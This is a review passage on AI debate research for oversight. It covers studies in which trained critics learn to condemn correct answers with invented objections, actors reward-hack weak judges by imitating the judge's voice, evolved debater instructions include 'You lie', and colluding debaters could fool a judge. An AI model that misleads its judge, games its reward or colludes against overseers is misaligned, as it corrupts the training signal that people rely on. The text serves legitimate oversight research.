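Two studies in 2026 moved debate to mathematics, where the judge can see everything but may not be able to follow it. Both let the actor choose its own answer and always rewarded the critic for getting that answer rejected. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, found that debate protected the judge from reward hacking. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. In the other study, Wells and colleagues found that debate made the actor more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge.

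Wells and colleagues used the harder problems from the MATH set. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open 30-billion-parameter model, played both actor and critic. The judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and another copy of the Qwen model in others. In the short version of the debate, the actor answered and the critic replied. In the long version, the actor then wrote a rebuttal and the critic replied again. For comparison, the researchers trained one actor with the same judge but no critic, and another with the answer key as its reward.

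On problems held out from training, accuracy rose in every run, including those with no critic. With the Llama judge, actors trained with either version of debate were more accurate than the actor trained alone but less accurate than the one trained with the key. With the Qwen judge, the four methods were hard to tell apart. That judge could distinguish right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

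The judges' verdicts got worse over the same period. In the long debates, the Llama judge's agreement with the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and by less. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in strong emotional language. They call these spurious critiques. In the long debates, the critic would also agree with the actor at first, then turn against the solution in its closing statement, when the actor could no longer reply.

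The researchers blame the rules of the game, which reward the critic only for persuading the judge that the answer is wrong and let it speak last. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the actor can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would work or whether new tricks would replace the old ones.

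Like DeepSeek's meta-verification, the penalty requires someone to do the checking, and a judge that has just accepted a spurious objection is a poor choice. Simultaneous closing statements would remove the advantage of speaking last, but the critic would still get no reward for approving a right answer.

These results come from a single run of each version, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the actor alone, so the comparison between methods is weak. The evidence for spurious critiques is stronger, because they appeared with both judges.

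### What a misled judge can still teach

It seems odd that an actor could improve while its judge was increasingly rejecting right answers. But Wells and colleagues' training, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem, so a judge that becomes equally harsh towards every answer changes nothing. What matters is

reward for being right = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

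As long as this difference is positive, training favors right answers on average. The table shows three imaginary judges, each reading 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Actor's average reward | Reward for being right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Misled by the actor | 69 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
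| Misled by the critic | 20 of 70 | 29 of 30 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The last judge gets most of its verdicts wrong, but it accepts 29% of right answers and only 3% of wrong ones, so an actor trained with it still has an incentive to solve the problems. That incentive is less than half as strong as before, and it would disappear if the critic won every debate.

The final column shows the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Kenton and colleagues use to measure how well the judge's verdicts track the truth:

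MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* counts right answers accepted, *TN* wrong answers rejected, *FP* wrong answers accepted and *FN* right answers rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Unlike the actor's reward, the MCC falls when either side misleads the judge. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking, so by their definition a critic can hack the judge while the actor keeps learning.

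### Google DeepMind's debates

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the AIME competition. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This setup imitates a future in which an older model supervises the training of a stronger one.

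In the baseline, the judge read the actor's solution alone. In the main form of debate, a critic replied to the solution before the judge decided, and in a longer form the actor then wrote a rebuttal. One model learned to play both roles. The judge considered each exchange eight times, and the share of votes for the actor set both rewards:

actor's reward = *r*; critic's reward = 1 − *r*

If six of the eight votes went to the actor, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers also penalized critiques that exceeded a word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where they used it to determine the reward.

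On held-out problems, the actor's accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had a higher peak than the baseline at 99.87%, but they note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

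They give more weight to what happened after the peak. In the baseline, the actor's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. This stability matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Slower training may explain some of this stability. To keep the debates stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the actor's solutions. An actor that learns more slowly may also take longer to discover how to mislead the judge. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much of the benefit came from the critic. Slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, though.

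The baseline actor learned to mislead. It claimed authority, took unjustified shortcuts and declared problems flawed. It also wrote comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60% of the way through. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one printed example, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters in order during the day, and letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The problem is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The actor assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, which left only the choice of which of the first seven letters remained, so it answered 2⁷ = 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might have been typed before lunch or might arrive after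 some of the remaining letters have been typed. The judge repeated the actor's reasoning and accepted it.

With a critic present, the actor still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it dropped the other tricks.

### From nitpicking to invention

The critic's habits depended heavily on the judge. With the standard judge, it often pointed out steps that the actor had skipped or failed to justify. It also nitpicked, for instance by complaining that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Such complaints sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

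In one example of a good critique, the actor found a lower limit for a sum of three positive numbers and assumed the sum could reach it. The critic correctly objected that no three positive numbers give that sum, and the judge rejected the answer. In an example of a bad critique, the actor solved a logarithm problem correctly, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

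Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm right solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved the same way as a critic prompted to find the strongest evidence against every solution.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge was easy to sway, and the critic now relied mostly on bluffs. It emphatically made false claims about what the actor had written or how the actor had read the problem. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes.

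Letting the actor reply to the critique helped with the weakened judge but brought no advantage with the standard one. The weakened judge's MCC was most stable when the actor had a rebuttal, less stable with only a critique, and least stable with no critic. The actor's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the actor was almost as accurate with the weakened judge as it was with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The actor also turned to emphatic and accusatory language in its rebuttals, but the judge went back to considering mathematical details.

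These descriptions come from a partly automated reading of transcripts, and Kenton and colleagues don't report how many objections were false. They do show that a critic can gain as much from an invented fault as from a real one when the judge can't work through the algebra. When the judge can, inventing faults doesn't help the critic, so it looks for real gaps or trivial ambiguities.

Even the nitpicking critic needed a strict word limit. In early experiments without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably hack the judge unless developers restrict what it can do. With a 150-word limit, the critic was already more aggressive than with shorter ones. But a short limit also makes subtle errors harder to explain.

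### A critic that is allowed to lie

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that shares the paper's title, DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that their critic may lie, and they would still consider the debate to be working correctly if it did. After training, they keep only the actor's first answer and discard the rest. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

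An experiment with deliberately dishonest debaters supports the idea that the actor can learn from such a critic. The researchers told the actor to give a wrong but convincing answer, and told the critic to always lead the judge to the wrong verdict. With the weakened judge, the actor soon ignored its instructions and solved the problems, because that was the easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors that the judge believed. The judge's verdicts were worse than in debates without these instructions, but the actor's accuracy peaked at about the same level.

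An actor can improve while its critic's statements get worse. The actor's reward depends on whether right answers survive criticism more often than wrong ones, which they can do even when much of the criticism is false. A false objection may even push the actor to justify its steps more fully. The critic's reward depends only on the verdict, so nothing in the training makes its statements true. As the actor improves, the critic also finds fewer real errors to report.

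This trade-off works only for developers who don't need the critiques themselves. Brown-Cohen and Kenton mention that developers could also run the whole debate occasionally after training to catch bad behaviour by the actor. A critic that has learned to object to everything would be bad at this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also admit that the critic fell short of the attorney ideal. Alongside specific objections, it made many superficial attempts to pressure the judge, which they describe as apparent judge hacking. When they removed the limit on the length of its critiques, the actor's accuracy collapsed during training. One would expect this from the difference in acceptance rates, because an actor that always loses gets the same reward for right and wrong answers.

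### Convincing the judge of the truth

An obvious remedy is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whatever that is. Kenton and colleagues tried this in a separate test. They froze the actor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used the answer key to train the critic in two ways:

direct version: reward the critic for correctly classifying the solution as right or wrong

persuasion version: reward the critic when the judge reaches the correct verdict after reading the critique

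The direct version worked reasonably well, so the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones. In the persuasion version, its reward increased only slowly. Kenton and colleagues point out that the two rewards are on different scales, but the result suggests that judging correctness was not the main obstacle.

They suggest that the judge's verdicts may vary too much by chance for the critic to learn which arguments work, or that the judge may keep its initial verdict regardless of the critique. In the second case, good and bad critiques earn the same reward, so the critic learns nothing from comparing them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) fits the second explanation, since it found that debate led people, but not weaker models, to correct their judgements. No one has tested either explanation directly on the DeepMind judge.

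The critic also has to do more in the persuasion version than in ordinary debate. It must defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones, and it can't rely on the judge's blind spots. Kenton and colleagues think this is considerably harder to learn than finding fault. A stubborn judge might reject invented objections and good ones alike, which would protect the actor but give the critic little reward for improving.

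This remedy is limited to problems with an answer key. For those problems, developers can train the actor directly on the key and don't need a debate.

### Why the two studies disagree

Despite their different conclusions, both studies found that debate with a weaker judge produced a more accurate actor than training without a critic. The critic tried to mislead in both, but the studies differ on whether it succeeded.

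| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Harder part of MATH | Similar to AIME |
| Length of a critique | Up to 768 tokens | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, or actor in the longer form |
| Effect on the judge | Rejected more right answers | Stayed accurate for longer than without a critic |

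Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them, so they think Wells and colleagues had to hold it back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind debaters were more capable and had more to learn about solving problems and finding errors.

Problem difficulty could matter because it affects how many real errors the critic can find. If an actor gets 95% of its answers right, the critic meets only five wrong answers in every hundred and can win the other 95 debates only with a bad objection. If the actor is right 75% of the time, the critic has 25 real errors to find, so learning to find them is rewarded five times as often. This advantage shrinks as the actor improves, so harder problems may only delay the point at which the critic learns to win with bad objections.

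Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules of the game, and they expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks. DeepMind's results give this considerable support. Its critic had the same incentive, and it overwhelmed the judge as soon as the researchers removed the word limit. It also began to fabricate when they weakened the judge. Giving the actor the last word helped in that case, as Wells and colleagues' account would predict, although the rebuttal also gave the judge more to read.

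The critic's incentive to mislead therefore seems to come from the game, while the judge's strength, the difficulty of the problems and the word limit determine how well the critic succeeds in misleading the judge. Both teams changed the judge while keeping the same debaters, and Kenton and colleagues also varied the word limit, but neither team compared easy and hard problems with the same models.

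The studies also leave open whether the critic is worth training. In DeepMind's preliminary tests, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must learn alongside the actor. But they cite another experiment that imitated training by choosing the best of many sampled arguments. There, adding a critic improved accuracy, and optimising that critic raised it only a little further.

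### What theory predicts about opponents and unreliable judges

The original theory of debate describes how perfect players would behave, but it doesn't show that training will produce such players. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in prover–estimator games, a variant in which one model has to convince another that estimates how likely its claims are to be true. Training did not reliably find the ideal strategy, although one existed, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

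Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, analyze the learning itself mathematically. In their model, yes-or-no questions arrive one at a time. The actor answers, the actor and critic argue, and a judge returns a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count the actor's wrong answers, so, like the DeepMind team, they don't require the arguments to be true.

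Rewarding a critic for winning can leave it with no reason to object. Some correct answers come with an argument that no critic can defeat. In the worst case, the critic meets such an answer every time and loses whatever it does, so a critic that prepares only for the worst case has no reason to prefer one strategy to another and might never object. In one small example, this leaves the actor wrong at least a quarter of the time on average, however long the game lasts.

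The remedy is to minimise regret, which for the critic means

regret = debates lost − debates that no critic could have won

A critic with low regret must win the debates it can win. In the same example, the actor then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average over the whole game. More generally, the actor's mistakes can't exceed the two debaters' combined regret.

But opponents can learn badly even when both minimise regret. In another example, the debaters already know the answer to every question but one, and must discover that answer. Each of the other questions needs a different winning argument, which the actor can only guess. An actor that prepares for the worst case must therefore expect to lose half its debates even when its answers are right. It can meet that standard while guessing the unknown answer every time that question comes up, and it may be wrong in half of all rounds. Debaters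 that cooperate need only one verdict on that question and make at most one mistake.

Wrong verdicts make learning much harder, even for cooperating debaters. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which such debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average with a perfect judge, however long the game lasts. If the judge instead errs *k* times on average, no strategy can guarantee fewer than 1.5*k* mistakes, so a thousand wrong verdicts can lead to at least 1,500 wrong answers. In harder cases, mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* × *d*, where *d* is the number that even the best debaters might make with a perfect judge. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the labels directly, and its mistakes can stay close to the number of wrong labels. A debater has only verdicts to learn from, so each wrong verdict can mislead it about more than one question.

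These are constructed worst cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often a judge like Flash Lite would mislead an actor. But they make the judges' worsening verdicts in the two mathematics studies more worrying, because small increases in a judge's error rate could have larger effects on what the actor learns.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters, but in their model these debaters share the goal of making as few real mistakes as possible. In practice the judge determines the reward, and two models that shared a reward for winning its approval could agree on a convincing wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn of the same danger when models are already misaligned, since colluding debaters could easily fool the judge.

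## Whether arguments chosen for persuasiveness lead judges to the truth

Researchers can also study debate without training the debaters. They have a model write many arguments, keep the ones a judge is most likely to believe, and measure whether the judge reaches the right answer. If even this mild selection for persuasiveness misleads the judge, training debaters on the judge's verdict looks risky. If the selected arguments help, the verdict may be a better reward than the habits of trained critics suggest.

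### A story that only the debaters have read

The result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made this approach look promising. Debaters argued for a right and a wrong answer about a story that the judge never saw, in much the same setting that Arnesen and colleagues later used for training. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story's text, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

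To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-N sampling. They generated up to 32 versions of each argument and had another model pick the one a judge would find most convincing. Like the judge, that model had not read the story, and its selection did not depend on which answer was right.

When each argument was chosen from 16 versions, debate raised the share of questions a model judge got right from 48% with no help to 76%, and the share human judges got right from 60% to 88%. The study also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. With consultancy, model judges got 54% right and human judges 78%.

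Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between 20 debaters and rated them with the Elo system from chess, in which

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^*d*), where *d* = (B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400

Each debater had one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. If the first is 100 points higher, the side with the right answer wins 64% of debates between two copies of that debater. Debaters were generally rated higher when defending right answers, and the gap was wider for more persuasive debaters, so judges who heard them were more accurate. With a single adviser, judges were less accurate when the adviser was more persuasive, because selecting arguments for persuasiveness helped advisers more when they defended wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so selection mainly helped them find deceptive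 ways to defend wrong ones.

The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the quotations. It fell when the debaters could only argue, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When the debaters could only quote, accuracy rose above its level in the normal debates. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, since a debater could otherwise invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. The human judges' mistakes also came mostly from weak arguments on the correct side, usually because that debater had chosen poor quotations. So it is hard to tell how much the judges learned from the arguments and how much from the quoted passages.

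### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate without that advantage in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine sets of questions. In three, the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters could. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge and debaters had the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, choosing each argument from four versions.

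Judges always did better with debate than with a single adviser. On the questions with a hidden text, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, also did better with debate than when left to guess. But all the judges did better still when they could read the text.

On the text-only questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the effect of debate depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than when it answered directly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, which was probably too weak to learn much from it. It also lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself and could learn only what it could already work out alone.

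The single adviser in these comparisons is a weak baseline for debate, because it has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at only the cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. The judge believed the adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, the judge caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected a few more of the right ones.

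A debate that makes the judge reject more wrong answers and more right ones can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged and still give a better training signal. Suppose the judge rejects 20 more of every 100 wrong answers and 4 more of every 100 right ones. If 84% of answers are right, the judge gains 3.2 correct verdicts per 100 answers and loses 3.4, so accuracy barely changes. But an actor learns from the difference between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, and that difference grows by 16 percentage points.

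### Selecting from a tree of answers and critiques

In 2026 the research organisation Arcadia Alignment measured this more directly using best-of-N sampling. It checked whether the answers the judge favored were right, instead of counting the judge's correct verdicts.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of more than 52,000 texts. The judge, a weaker model called Qwen3.6-35B, read the exchanges and gave a probability that the answer was right. Selection then worked backwards from the end of the exchanges to the answers. Among the critiques of an answer, it favored those that lowered the judge's probability the most. The average probability after this step became the answer's score, and answers with the highest scores were favored.

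The strength of the selection is adjustable. Best-of-*n* means drawing *n* texts at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the best. If the pool holds *N* texts ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), then

chance of choosing the text ranked *r* = (*r* ÷ *N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1) ÷ *N*)^*n*

With 50 answers and *n* = 10, the top answer has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% if one answer is picked at random. The researchers could therefore vary the pressure on the actor and the critic separately without generating any new text.

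The experiments used 28 questions drawn from programming problems, visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. When the judge read the answers alone, stronger selection for persuasiveness on the programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. On the puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic countered the overfitting on the programming problems and the proofs. Adding a rebuttal further improved results on the programming problems and puzzles but made the selected proofs worse.

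On the programming problems and puzzles, debate did better than actors that could write as much before answering as a full debate contained, so the extra text does not fully explain its advantage there. But on the proofs, letting actors write more before answering helped more than debate did.

Selecting the most damaging critiques made essentially no difference to accuracy on any of the three sets. This does not rule out a small benefit, because stronger selection leaves fewer texts, which makes the estimates noisier. The comparison also put the selected critic at a disadvantage, because the unselected critic's score was an average over all 50 critiques of an answer, which reduces the noise from any single critique. A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post found that this averaging had a large effect and that picking the harshest critiques added little, except on programming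 problems with rebuttals.

Selecting critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, because the strongest ones were better at producing a counterexample. One of these problems is to find the expected number of moves a random walk takes to visit every point on a tree with several arms of equal length. The actor guessed a formula from the one sample it had. The formula gives 6 for two arms of length 1. One critique also calculated 6 for this case and conceded that the formula matched, and the judge then gave the answer a 59% chance of being right. The most damaging critique said that the correct value was 4, and the judge's probability fell to zero.

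Both critiques were wrong about the value. It is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first tip, one to return to the centre, and on average three more to reach the other tip. Arcadia Alignment counts the second critique as a success, and it did lead the judge to the right verdict. But the selection would have rewarded the same sentence just as much if the formula had been correct and the judge had believed the criticism.

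On another problem, even the strongest critic could not find a counterexample, and selecting critiques made the chosen answers worse. The critic's instructions forbade it to concede, so it listed flaws anyway. It also had no private space to think, so it often raised several false objections before it found a real flaw, and by then those objections had made the judge less likely to believe it.

### Critics that know more than the judge

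In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge that can see everything. In their debates, one model solves a problem, and a second copy of that model decides whether to agree with the solution and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. They tested five pairs of models on programming and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and added three pairs on mathematics in a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

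The table shows how well the judges classified solutions. The scores are F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions and multiplied by 100. In the second column of scores, the actor also defends its own solution.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution alone | With actor's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
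| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

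Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairs as successes because debate beat the actor's defence. On mathematics, part of that margin arises because the defence lowered the judge's score. The gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 with a debate and 75.0 with only the solution, so debate did little more than reverse that drop. The first three rows are stronger evidence, since debate scored 15 to 19 points higher than the solution alone. In all three, a single critique did about as well as a full debate.

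In the original five pairs, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs that failed, the critic had no real advantage. In all five pairs, a model could check solutions more reliably than it could write them, so this alone was not enough for debate to help.

Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking the critic's word for them. They reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the correct verdict had done their own checking. Judges in the three successful pairs had done so in at least 91% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one.

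The evidence for this second condition is weaker. Both conditions were met in all three successes and neither was met in the two failures, so these five pairs cannot show which one mattered. The reported checking rates also cover only correct verdicts, although uncritical trust does the most harm when it leads to a wrong one. In their later post, Elasky and colleagues report that the stronger Qwen judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) fell from 87.5% when the critic was right to 46.6% when the critic was wrong. This judge had appeared to do its own checking for nearly every correct verdict in the review. The critic probably errs on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers describe the judge's behaviour as probably "rubber stamping". The second condition also fits poorly with the 2024 study, in which Kenton and colleagues found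 that making the judge reason before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

Unlike the critics in ordinary debate, this critic could agree with the solution, and nobody had selected its arguments for persuasiveness. A commenter objected that the method is therefore a more elaborate grader, not a test of adversarial debate. That is fair, but it makes the critic's mistakes a useful comparison. When it erred, it had usually missed that a solution was wrong, whereas critics trained to win debates learned to object to right answers. A critic with no incentive to object seems to invent fewer faults.

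### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which NeurIPS accepted in 2026, describes an experiment in which each person chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate about them and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The 100 pairs of statements covered ten subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that a ban on supersonic passenger flights had held back an existing market, and the false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and then lost interest.

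After a debate, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a session with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The 507 participants were spread across five experiments, and the debate figures fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right answers before and 53 after. Because this group started below the 50% expected from guessing, some of the rise may have come from people simply guessing again.

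Combining the judgements of several people who had read the same debate improved the results. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' results rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve them further.

Model judges with no instructions about what to believe started with far more knowledge, and debate affected them unevenly. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, roughly chance. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information it lacks. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so the judges could learn little from a debate but could still be talked out of what they knew.

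### Whether the truth is easier to argue

Debate relies on the truth having an advantage, and in most of these experiments it had one. In the 2024 DeepMind tournament, all five debaters did better when defending right answers. But the advantage did not clearly grow with a debater's skill, as it had in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Choosing the best of four arguments made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive without making the judge noticeably more accurate. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers had already trained these models to be honest, which may handicap a debater defending a falsehood. Khan and colleagues saw this in their own debaters, which often conceded when defending the wrong answer. Some of the apparent advantage of truth may therefore come from the models' earlier training, and training them to win debates could gradually remove it.

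A debater's persuasiveness might depend on its own opinion as well as on the facts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, which have no answer key. They took a model's belief to be the position it held consistently when they repeated and reworded a question. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. However, the judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever debater argued for it. If the judge and debaters tended to share opinions, a debater would win more often with its own view even if it argued no better for it.

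Another model, comparing individual arguments without knowing the debaters' beliefs, rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence. So a judge that rewards the quality of the writing could favor arguments that the debater itself rejects. When Carro and colleagues told the debaters that the judge held the opposite view, the debaters often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own.

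Selection over many rounds can favor lies. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved instructions for debaters instead of selecting their arguments. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The deception family included "You invent data" and "You lie". Debaters followed the instructions while arguing about stories that the judge could not read. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the worst half of each family (or the best half, for the family of deliberately inept instructions), and a model wrote new variants of the rest.

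In a published run with a 7-billion-parameter model, logical strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. In another run, instructions that won more debates also led to higher judge accuracy on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. These findings are compatible because the researchers measured accuracy in debates where both sides followed the same instruction. A deceptive style can beat other styles even if the judge still finds the truth when both sides use it. The correlation also includes the inept family of strategies, which widens the range of results and probably overstates the link among serious strategies.

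Reedi and colleagues also evolved instructions for helping the judge reach the right answer. These did better on the questions used for selection but often no better on new ones. The gap between selection questions and new ones was up to 13.9 percentage points smaller with the persuasive instructions. Selecting for persuasion never uses the answer key, so it is less likely to overfit to the known answers. This helps when examples are scarce, and some of these runs used only three questions. With 100 questions and a 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was slightly smaller with the instructions selected for truth.

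Judges can also move away from the truth when they confer. In the 2026 study with human and model judges, the researchers gave model judges a true or false belief about a subject and formed panels of three or seven. In panels of copies of one model, minority judges with the right answer gave it up more often than minority judges with a wrong answer corrected it (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). In panels of different models, corrections were more common, though the difference was statistically clear only in panels of seven. The researchers' instructions may have made the judges less willing to give up false beliefs, so the result doesn't clearly show that lies are more persuasive. It does show that agreement among copies of one judge is a poor sign that an argument was sound.

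### Conditions that the positive results share

Debate most clearly helped judges when the debaters had something the judge lacked and a second debater could challenge the first. Depending on the study, the debaters had the text of a story, the ability to solve a puzzle, or knowledge of an unfamiliar subject. The judge also had to be capable of using what the debaters offered. Very weak judges gained little or lost accuracy, and judges that already knew as much as the debaters had little to gain.

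Judges did better when they could check a claim more easily than they could discover it alone, as with a verified quotation, a failing test case or a wrong square in a puzzle. The main exception is the people who read about supersonic aircraft, who had no such check but still improved, though only to 57.6%.

Selection in these experiments was also much weaker than in training. Khan and colleagues mostly chose among 16 arguments and the 2024 DeepMind study among four, while Elasky and colleagues did no selection. Best-of-N also works on one question at a time, so it cannot teach a critic a trick that works on every question, such as condemning every solution, which the trained critics learned to do. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for debate training to work.

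## Arguments and critiques rewarded for human approval

People cannot rate every text a model writes during training, so developers usually collect a limited set of human ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the main model to score well on the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters tend to miss certain errors, the reward model can miss them too, and the main model can learn to exploit this.

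One early attempt to train a critic this way went fairly well. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code.

### Bugs that the raters had planted

A rater may not be able to tell whether an obscure objection to an unfamiliar program is true. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This requirement made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

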